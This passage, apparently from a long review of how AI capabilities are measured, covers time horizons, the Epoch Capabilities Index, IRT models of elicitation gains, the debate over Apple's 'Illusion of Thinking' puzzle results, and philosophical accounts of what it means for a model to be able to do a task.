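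*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post with published code, examined the human times in more detail. METR averages only the successful attempts, but people who gave up had also spent time on the task. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lowered them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

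*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released on November 20, 2026, gives new figures. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended and far longer tasks than the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish, called their horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a twofold error in a horizon equals less than four months of progress.

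Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore describes tasks with a checkable result, and a suite with a larger share of judgement tasks could give a much shorter horizon.

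The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise unusually fast. Testers would have to check this for each new range of lengths, and timing several people on a week-long task is expensive.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

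Time horizons require a human time for every task, which most benchmarks don't have. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, does without one. It also relies on IRT, but it treats a whole benchmark roughly as though it were a single item, with its own difficulty D and slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability. Models that have taken two benchmarks connect them, just as models with shared items connected the rest of the items in the earlier Rasch example.

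In an invented example, every slope is 1. An old model scores 73% on benchmark P and 27% on benchmark Q. A new model has not been tested on P, but it scores 88% on Q and 50% on R. If the old model's capability is set at 0, P has a difficulty of −1 and Q a difficulty of 1. The new model's log odds on Q are 2, so its capability is 3, and R also has a difficulty of 3. Both models and all three benchmarks are now on the same scale. When P saturates, the scale can continue with Q and R, so researchers can track progress for longer than any one benchmark remains useful.

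Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the tradeoff for combining so many benchmarks. A model at 166 is stronger than one at 164, but the numbers don't indicate what either can do. The index also can't separate a model from its evaluation conditions unless someone records them. If the new model took Q with a better scaffold than the old one, any gain from the scaffold would count toward the new model's score.

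The order of the leading models depends on the kind of benchmark. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores for the two fields:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, a record at the time. Here the models' ranking depends on the type of benchmark, just as the ranking of A and B depended on difficulty. Adding more software benchmarks to the index could put Fable 5.1 ahead overall. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar limitation when fitting a single ability across six benchmarks gave worse results than fitting a separate ability for each.

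*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of all models, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

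## Why the effect of elicitation depends on item difficulty

Evaluators usually report an elicitation gap in percentage points, as though a better prompt or scaffold were worth the same number of points everywhere. The Rasch model shows why it isn't. Suppose better elicitation adds 1.1 to a model's ability on the log-odds scale. Since e^1.1 is about 3, the odds of success triple on every item, and the success rates change like this:

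| Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

For a small improvement δ, the gain is roughly δ × P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. The same improvement could produce a gap of one point on an easy benchmark and 25 points on a harder one, so an evaluator who used only the easy benchmark might wrongly conclude that elicitation hardly matters for this model. Even the one-point gain may matter more than it seems to, because it removes two-thirds of the failures. The scaffold gaps that Starace measured for Opus on GAIA, 3 points at Level 1 and 28 at Level 2, fit this pattern.

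Converting average scores to log odds doesn't make the gaps between them comparable. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's items 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, for an average of 50%. Tripling the odds on every item raises the average only to 52.5%. The model's ability has risen by 1.1 in log odds, but the log odds of its average score have risen by only 0.1.

### When a tool removes a source of difficulty

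Elicitation that shifts the log odds of success equally on every item leaves the items in the same order of difficulty, but some kinds of elicitation change the order. Suppose a model gets 5% of long multiplications right and 60% of a set of riddles. With a calculator, it gets 99% of the multiplications right and still 60% of the riddles, so the multiplications are now easier than the riddles. In a formula that calculates difficulty from an item's features, such as the LLTM, the calculator reduces the weight on the number of digits to almost zero.

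A prompt can have a milder effect of the same kind. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that models became less accurate at multiplying 7,869 by a number as that number got longer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, it became more accurate than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with a plain prompt.

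Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured how running code affects models' success on problems whose amount of calculation can be adjusted. Each problem has a hidden formula with many terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and must identify the next term. It first has to cancel the effect of all the earlier terms, so the calculation gets longer as the number of earlier terms (the depth) increases. A guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being correct. The table shows how many problems two leading models solved.

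| Depth | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused four of Sol's six failures with code at depth 255.

These figures alone don't rule out an equal shift. Going from 3% to 98% at depth 127 adds about 7.4 to Opus's log odds. The same addition at depth 15 would take it from 60% to over 99.9%, which is consistent with ten out of ten. Better evidence comes from a smaller model in the study, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Without code, its accuracy fell towards chance as depth increased. With code, its accuracy recovered to near-perfect at the larger depths, whereas an equal shift would have left it falling with depth.

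The models had to run the code to benefit from it. Koplow and colleagues let two small models solve a problem at depth 31 with code, then switched off execution for the next problem and left the working program and its output in the context. Neither model got more than 0.4% of the new problems right, even after three chances to revise its answer.

### The same items under two conditions

An evaluator who gives the model the same items under both conditions can measure the effect of elicitation without knowing how hard the items are. The difficulty cancels, as it does when two models are compared on a shared item, so the difference in log odds is θ₁ − θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities under the first and second conditions.

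With one attempt per item under each condition, the evaluator can estimate the difference by counting the items that the model solves under only one of them. For any item, the probability of success under only the first condition, divided by the probability of success under only the second, is

P₁(1 − P₂) / [(1 − P₁)P₂] = exp(θ₁ − θ₂)

If the model solves 30 items only with a new prompt and 10 only with the old one, the estimated improvement is log(30/10), or about 1.1. A harder or easier benchmark should give about the same estimate, although it would have to be larger to include 40 items on which the two prompts give different results.

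This method assumes that the change in conditions shifts every item equally. The evaluator can check this by grouping the items by a feature such as the number of digits and calculating the ratio for each group. In a comparison with and without a calculator, the ratio would differ greatly between groups.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, applied the same idea to the language of the prompt. They gave about 80 AI models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions were about local culture and the rest required no local knowledge. The researchers fitted a Rasch model in which each question has the same difficulty in every language, but an AI model's ability can vary by language and type of question.

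On the general questions, the AI models did worse in the local language than in English in every case shown in the main results, by 0.79 on average. A difference of that size lowers a 50% chance of success to 31%, but a 90% chance only to 80%. Results on the cultural questions were mixed. In Telugu and Nepali, for example, the models were 1.22 behind English on the general questions but only 0.27 behind on the cultural ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 0.95 difference between these gaps as better access to local knowledge through the local language, an advantage hidden by the models' weaker command of that language. They found a positive difference in 98% of combinations of model and language.

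Zhang and colleagues' central assumption is that a question is equally hard in both languages, which would be false if the translation were poor. The general questions are translations from English, and they translated the cultural ones into English. Poor translations would therefore lower the local-language scores on the general questions and the English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects would make the local language's supposed advantage look larger. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

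### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published an experiment in which the researchers controlled difficulty directly. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger:

- *Tower of Hanoi*: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
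- *Checker Jumping*: make n red and n blue checkers change places along a line.
- *River Crossing*: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- *Blocks World*: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, without tools, in at most 64,000 tokens. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

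Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

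"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models on puzzles of different sizes. The standard versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones. If reasoning raised the log odds of success by the same amount on every puzzle, the results would look nearly the same, with a large gain on medium puzzles and hardly any on small or large ones. This would not explain why the standard versions sometimes did better on the smallest puzzles, possibly because the reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

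### Output limits, impossible puzzles and answers in code

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen credits to the AI model Claude Opus. The paper makes three main objections.

The first concerns output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a model with 64,000 tokens can write out the full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. In another person's replication, a model wrote that it would stop early to keep its answer short, and a marking program would count that as a failure to solve the puzzle. Lawsen originally put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, but corrected this after readers pointed out that they don't. The corrected limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, so Lawsen now suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much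 they can write.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. An illegal move is an error rather than a shortened answer, so output limits don't explain most of the collapse.

Lawsen's second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds k people can carry n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. In Apple's tests, the boat held three people for the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles, but noted that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large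 Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided the problem by using only Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of writing out the solution themselves. The models did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy firmly. The full solution would have 32,767 moves and take more than 300,000 tokens. The program is the same length for 3 disks as for 15, so asking for code removes the number of disks as a source of difficulty, much as a calculator removes the number of digits.

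Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They are right that the program doesn't show whether a model can carry out the steps. But the list of moves is an equally poor test of whether the model knows the method. Neither shows whether the model could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

The critics also questioned whether longer puzzles demand more reasoning. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes the blogger Sean Goedecke's objection that the puzzles require following an algorithm more than the kind of reasoning used in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, welcomed Apple's results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The number of moves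 can't be used to compare the difficulty of different puzzles, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

### Small errors over many moves

A solver who knows the method and gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. The success rate can therefore collapse as the number of moves grows, even if the solver's reasoning doesn't break down.

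However, a constant error rate doesn't fit the results well. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but nearly all of Claude's attempts at that size were wrong. Randomness in choosing words doesn't explain the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed it by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, the model's accuracy collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling the model still solved 18.2% of puzzles that size.

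Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism by which it picks out relevant earlier text, build up together over a long task. The model makes a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. In the resulting formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task c, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model might go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

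accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

With r at 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% for 31 moves, 63% for 100, 14% for 255 and 1% for 1,023. Accuracy stays high and then drops steeply, although the model does not change.

They tested this by asking three models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied an explicit rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, and the formula fitted the curve well. It also fitted most of the other seven tasks, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model use a fixed method. A good fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, but it does show that a sudden collapse isn't evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. Small errors accumulating over many moves can't explain the failures on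 a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

### Tests on newer models

In an early replication, dividing the work into smaller steps didn't prevent the collapse. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through Tower of Hanoi in stages, did reasonably well with up to seven disks and failed with eight or more.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The stronger models could solve larger puzzles. GPT-5 Pro gave valid solutions in about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, and both did well on River Crossing, where the others often failed. But average success dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although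 it was the best model overall.

Utsho and colleagues interpret these abrupt failures as a sign of brittle heuristics, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But their formula for success over many steps, p^L, also predicts a steep fall for a solver that follows the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake. They also count an answer as a collapse if the model doesn't finish a readable solution within its token budget, so their measure is open to Lawsen's objection about output limits.

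*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World, often by writing out which blocks they must move first. Koplow and colleagues studied later models than any of these puzzle studies did, and their results suggest that long calculations without code are still a weakness.

Apple's main observation therefore holds in a narrower form. The reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions that fitted within their token limits, even when the prompt contained the method, and they failed some short River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions. Newer models start to fail at a higher level of difficulty, and on problems like those of Koplow and colleagues, running code largely removes the effect of length. It is still unclear why models write less reasoning as problems approach the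 difficulty at which accuracy collapses. According to The Decoder, the replication found that models use more tokens while they appear to treat a problem as solvable.

The inference to a fundamental barrier is unsound because failure at long, error-free execution without tools is not the same as failure at reasoning in general. Koplow and colleagues see signs of some wider reasoning ability in reported solutions to previously unsolved problems. Their example is a manuscript OpenAI released in September 2026, with a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

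## When a score supports the claim that a model can do something

Apple's researchers and their critics largely agreed about which puzzles the models had solved but disagreed about what the models were able to do. More scores can't settle that disagreement until both sides know what "able" means. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes capability easy to measure, but it also implies that a model tested with a bad prompt lacks the capability until someone writes a better prompt.

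Most evaluators hold a more generous view. As the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. This means S*, the highest score that any conditions would produce, has to be high enough to count as reliable.

The word "reliably" rules out success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any given correct answer, but nobody would conclude that it can add or translate.

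The phrase "some conditions" allows for failures caused by the test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example from research on infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when they watched puppet shows in which objects floated without support, they stared longer, as if surprised. They knew that objects fall, and may have dropped the toys only because they couldn't control their hands well.

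Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts may prevent them from speaking English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn a language than their failure to speak, which their vocal tracts might explain.

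### Successes that don't count

Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success under some conditions isn't enough to show that a model can do a task. In one of their examples, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. In another, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before asking the same question, and the model happens to output 57. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

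Prompts that contain the answer are a serious problem for the usual view, which holds that a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under some conditions. An evaluator could write a prompt template that includes the answer to every item, and any model that can copy text would then count as able to do everything in the benchmark.

Real evaluations have subtler versions of the problem. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. They also cite McCoy and colleagues' work on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple rules explained most of its success, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When McCoy and colleagues wrote items on which the rules gave the wrong answer,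 BERT's performance fell. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise skin cancer but relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because rulers were less common in photographs of harmless growths.

Relying on a shortcut doesn't always rule out having an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries by their condition because the forgeries he has seen happen to be in worse shape. If his rule worked for every vase, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries by using it. The rule's success is a coincidence only because a Ming vase could be battered or a forgery pristine. Similarly, if Kevin had memorised the vases at one auction house, he could do the job there but not elsewhere.

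### Succeeding whenever the model tries

Harding and Sharadin exclude these coincidences by adding a requirement. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across items whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. For short, they say that the model "tries" to do X, but they don't assume that it has intentions. Their account adapts an idea that the philosopher G. E. Moore put forward in 1912, that a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to.

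They propose a behavioural test for whether an output is an attempt at the task. The output has to change when the evaluator changes the question in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes only the wording. The table shows the expected results for the three prompts about 23 + 34.

| Prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | A try at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
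| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57", then the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| Request for a random number, then the question | Varies | Varies | No |

A model can try to add and still get the sum wrong. That would be the case if it answered 56, changed its answer to 57 when 23 became 24, and kept to 56 when the wording changed. The evaluator can also test the rival explanation that the model is only copying the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number from 57 to 61 should change the output to 61.

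The full evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Decide how to measure X, and generate many items.
2. Choose several sets of conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run the model on every item.
4. Check whether each output is a try, using a test fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that aren't.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining items under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

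The negative conclusion in step 5 is too strong, because an evaluator can try only a few of the possible conditions.

The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain what different kinds of elicitation do. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples in a prompt help the model try the right task, while step-by-step working raises its chance of success once it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it try less often, but usually doesn't change its chance of success when it does try. Evaluation researchers have started to use this account, and Carro and colleagues include it in their framework for capability evaluations.

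### Fair comparisons

In HELM, a large evaluation framework from 2022, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts because they didn't want scores to depend on "model-specific incantations". Harding and Sharadin disagree that this makes the comparison fair, because the same prompt can hinder one model more than another. They recommend finding the conditions under which each model does best and comparing those results. The requirement that the model be trying rules out raising its score with a prompt that contains the answers.

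The philosopher Kittle (2023) gives a supporting example in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack, but no single test would show that both can, and in silence both would fail.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case among language models. With standard prompts, larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems. When instructed to be brief, the larger models did better than the smaller ones on those problems. The instruction contains no information about the solutions, so the larger models probably had the ability already.

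Liang and colleagues defend fixed prompts on the grounds that writing a prompt is something the user does. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do and what people can do with it are separate questions. A company whose staff will all use one standard prompt needs to know what its staff can do with the model, and a fixed prompt is the fairer test of that. Testing each model under its own best conditions also favours whichever model evaluators have worked on longest, as does repairing failed runs.

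Comparisons with people raise the same difficulty. Firestone suggests three ways to make them fairer, each based on research into image classifiers:

- *Give the machine human limits.* Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers looked for changes that would also fool classifiers fitted with a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people as well, at least at a glance.
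- *Give people the machine's limits.* Some classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
- *Adapt the task to each.* As researchers cropped a picture, people's accuracy collapsed at a certain size, while that of classifiers declined gradually. But the crops were ones chosen for people. With crops chosen for classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed too.

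None of these explanations applied to one difference between people and networks. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concludes that those networks, all from 2020 or earlier, really lacked the ability.

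Unequal preparation can distort comparisons between language models and people. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. Evaluators may also compare models with an idealised human who never makes careless mistakes, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

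### How discarding outputs can inflate the result

Step 4 of the protocol can make a weak model look reliable. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 problems however the evaluator words them. It gives wrong answers to the other 60, and those answers change with the wording. The behavioural test doesn't count those 60 outputs as tries, so the evaluator discards them and finds that the model succeeded on 40 out of 40.

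If t is the share of items on which the model tries, r its success rate on those items and g its success rate on the rest, then

score = t × r + (1 − t) × g

Here t is 0.4, r is 1 and g is 0, so the score is 40% even though the model always succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of items, but they don't say how narrow is too narrow. Reporting t together with r would at least let readers judge for themselves. The evaluator should also read some of the discarded outputs, because a model that worked on a problem and then guessed should be counted as having tried.

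Discarding outputs also leaves fewer items, which makes selection error worse. Suppose only 10 tries remain under each of 20 sets of conditions, and the model's true success rate is 60% under all of them. If the results are independent, the highest of the 20 measured success rates will average about 87%. Because step 5 requires success under only one set of conditions, the evaluator should confirm the result on held-out items.

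### What behaviour can't settle

The behavioural test can't distinguish two processes that give the same output for every input. Harding and Sharadin accept that it therefore can't separate a grasp of meaning from sensitivity to which words occur together, if the two lead to identical behaviour. Some tasks also allow no harmless changes to the input. In translation, almost any rewording of the original could change the correct answer. If a model may have memorised an item, it is also hard to know how much rewording would make it a new item.

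Harding and Sharadin suggest examining and altering the model's internal representations in such cases to see what happens. Some researchers regard internal evidence as generally better. *XCOMPS* (2025), a test of concepts in many languages, treats prompted answers as evidence of performance and patterns of internal activation as a "direct measure of competence". This goes too far, because a pattern may show that information is present in the model even if the model never uses it to answer a question. Altering the pattern and checking whether the answers change would give stronger evidence.

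### Older objections to conditional accounts

Philosophers have objected to conditional accounts of human ability for decades. Kittle retells an example by Keith Lehrer, in which Larry has such a strong aversion to red sweets that he can't try to take one. He would succeed if he tried, so he is able to take one according to a conditional account, yet he seems unable to.

Harding and Sharadin discuss an equivalent case for AI, in which a developer has trained a model so well that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. It would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability, but perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried. Their protocol gives no clear answer either, because there would be no outputs left to assess after step 4.

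They suggest, as a possible repair, that the ability requires an action that is practically available to the model and would lead to success. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. Kittle rejects a similar repair for people, arguing that asking whether Larry can try is the same as asking what he can do, so the added condition assumes what it was meant to explain. The version for language models is less circular because it replaces "can try" with a probability. But someone still has to decide how low the probability may be, and researchers disagreed about that same choice when they debated whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

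Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, raises two further problems. One is that a swimmer with a cramp can swim, in the ordinary sense, although she would fail if she tried now. Harding and Sharadin's account handles this case well because it requires success only under some conditions, and the cramp is a condition that can change.

Jaster also raises the problem that abilities come in degrees. Suppose Fred's forecasting method is right for 99% of weather patterns and Ted's for 55%. On a day when both methods work, both men would forecast correctly if they tried, so the simple conditional can't explain why Fred is better. Jaster concludes that having an ability means succeeding in a large enough proportion of possible situations. Harding and Sharadin's requirement of reliable success across many items is close to this. But the proportion depends on which situations one counts, just as a benchmark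 score depends on its mix of items.

### Capabilities as dispositions

People also use "can" for things that don't try to do anything. Kittle mentions the example that a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture. Voudouris and colleagues define capability without any reference to trying. They treat it as a disposition, a stable property defined by what would happen under certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and engineers can measure its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. On their account, a model's capability is similarly defined by how its chance of success changes as tasks become more demanding.

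They write this relationship as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, such as a correct answer, π stands for the relevant features of the situation, and θ for properties of the system. The features of π that matter for a capability are the demands of the task. A *propensity*, such as a tendency to lie, depends instead on incentives, such as whether anyone seems to be watching.

Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to an absurd way of measuring the temperature of a cup of tea. Someone without a thermometer dips eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of them react, so the person records the temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would usually give a higher figure, but so could a different set of objects, and the figure can't be converted into degrees.

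Their alternative has four steps:

1. Define the system whose capability is to be measured.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the task affect success.
3. Put those features on a scale before testing, without using the system's results.
4. Vary the features and record how the probability of success changes.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The evaluator varies these while keeping the model the same, and plots the success rate as a curve, or as a surface if several features vary. A single figure can summarise the result, such as the largest number of steps at which the model succeeds reliably. The experiments on Tower of Hanoi and on hidden formulas came close to this method because the researchers controlled task length.

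The method is hardest to apply where no one knows what makes a task difficult. Voudouris and colleagues concede that this is true of most AI capabilities, and Paquin and Jain's attempt to explain difficulty on MMLU by features of the questions shows how large the problem is. Capability may also not fit on a single scale. *Position* (2025) describes a theory in which capability is a set of separate skills, each of which a test-taker has or lacks. For example, the item 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so someone with only one of those skills could get it right only by guessing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) keeps scales but, like Zhou and colleagues, gives a model a separate level for each kind of demand.

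Voudouris and colleagues hope to use such curves to estimate dangerous capabilities by testing a model on harmless tasks with similar demands and extending the curve, much as engineers estimate the strength of materials without breaking them. This is risky if the success rate can drop suddenly as tasks get longer, as it does in Raju and Netrapalli's formula, because an evaluator who tested only short tasks would see no sign of the drop.

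### Which system the claim is about

A claim that "the model can do X" may refer to several systems.

| System | What stays fixed | What the result is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The trained parameters | Judging what someone with full access could get from it |
| Deployed model | The parameters, system prompt, sampling settings and filters | Judging what a customer can get from it |
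| Model with tools | The parameters, the scaffold and its tools | Judging what an agent can get done |

Harding and Sharadin define the model as its parameters and architecture, and treat everything else as conditions, including the software that divides text into tokens. They regard this division as mostly a matter of convention. Their rule of thumb is that anything evaluators keep the same in every test can count as part of the model. In their view, fine-tuning produces a new model, though success after a little fine-tuning is still indirect evidence about the original.

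Voudouris and colleagues also see no single correct choice, but they want evaluators to state which system they measured. A glass in a padded box is as fragile as before, although the glass and box together are hard to break. Likewise, if a filter blocks every harmful output, the deployed system can't produce such outputs, but the bare model still can. Researchers need to take the same care when they test how much an AI system helps people with a dangerous task, because the result also depends on the people's skill and motivation.

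The view that a model can do whatever it does reliably under some conditions is hard to apply when the model uses tools. Sol 5.6 rarely solved Koplow and colleagues' longer hidden-formula problems without code, but it nearly always did with it. On this view, Sol alone can solve these problems if the code interpreter counts as one of the conditions, but not if it counts as part of the system being tested. Sol deserves credit for writing the right program, but the interpreter does the long calculation, so a claim about calculating should name both. Claims based on the scaffolds that answered most theory-of-mind questions with fixed rules should likewise name both the model and the scaffold.

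### Two readings of a 70% score

Suppose two invented models each score 70% on a benchmark of additions with equal numbers of items at five lengths:

| Digits in each number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 100% | 70% |
| 8 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 0% | 70% |

Under Harding and Sharadin's account, an evaluator can answer yes or no after checking that the models are trying and deciding what counts as reliable. If reliable means at least 90% correct, neither model can add numbers of up to ten digits under these conditions, though a better prompt might change that. If the claim covers only numbers of up to six digits, A can add them and B can't. The 70% score is relevant evidence, but what it shows depends on which claim is being tested.

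Voudouris and colleagues would measure each model's capability by the whole column rather than by the 70% score. The column shows that A's success falls to 50% at eight digits, while the length of the numbers makes no difference to B. Something else must cause B's mistakes, perhaps carrying or the format of the answer, and the evaluator would have to vary that next.

The accounts also differ on how to interpret a very high score. Suppose a model gets 99% on two-digit additions and passes the test for trying. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, it can add two-digit numbers. For Voudouris and colleagues, the score is one point at the easy end of a curve, and we can infer little from it about the model's capability for arithmetic. The yes-or-no answer is enough for someone who only needs two-digit sums, but someone who wants to know about longer sums needs the curve.

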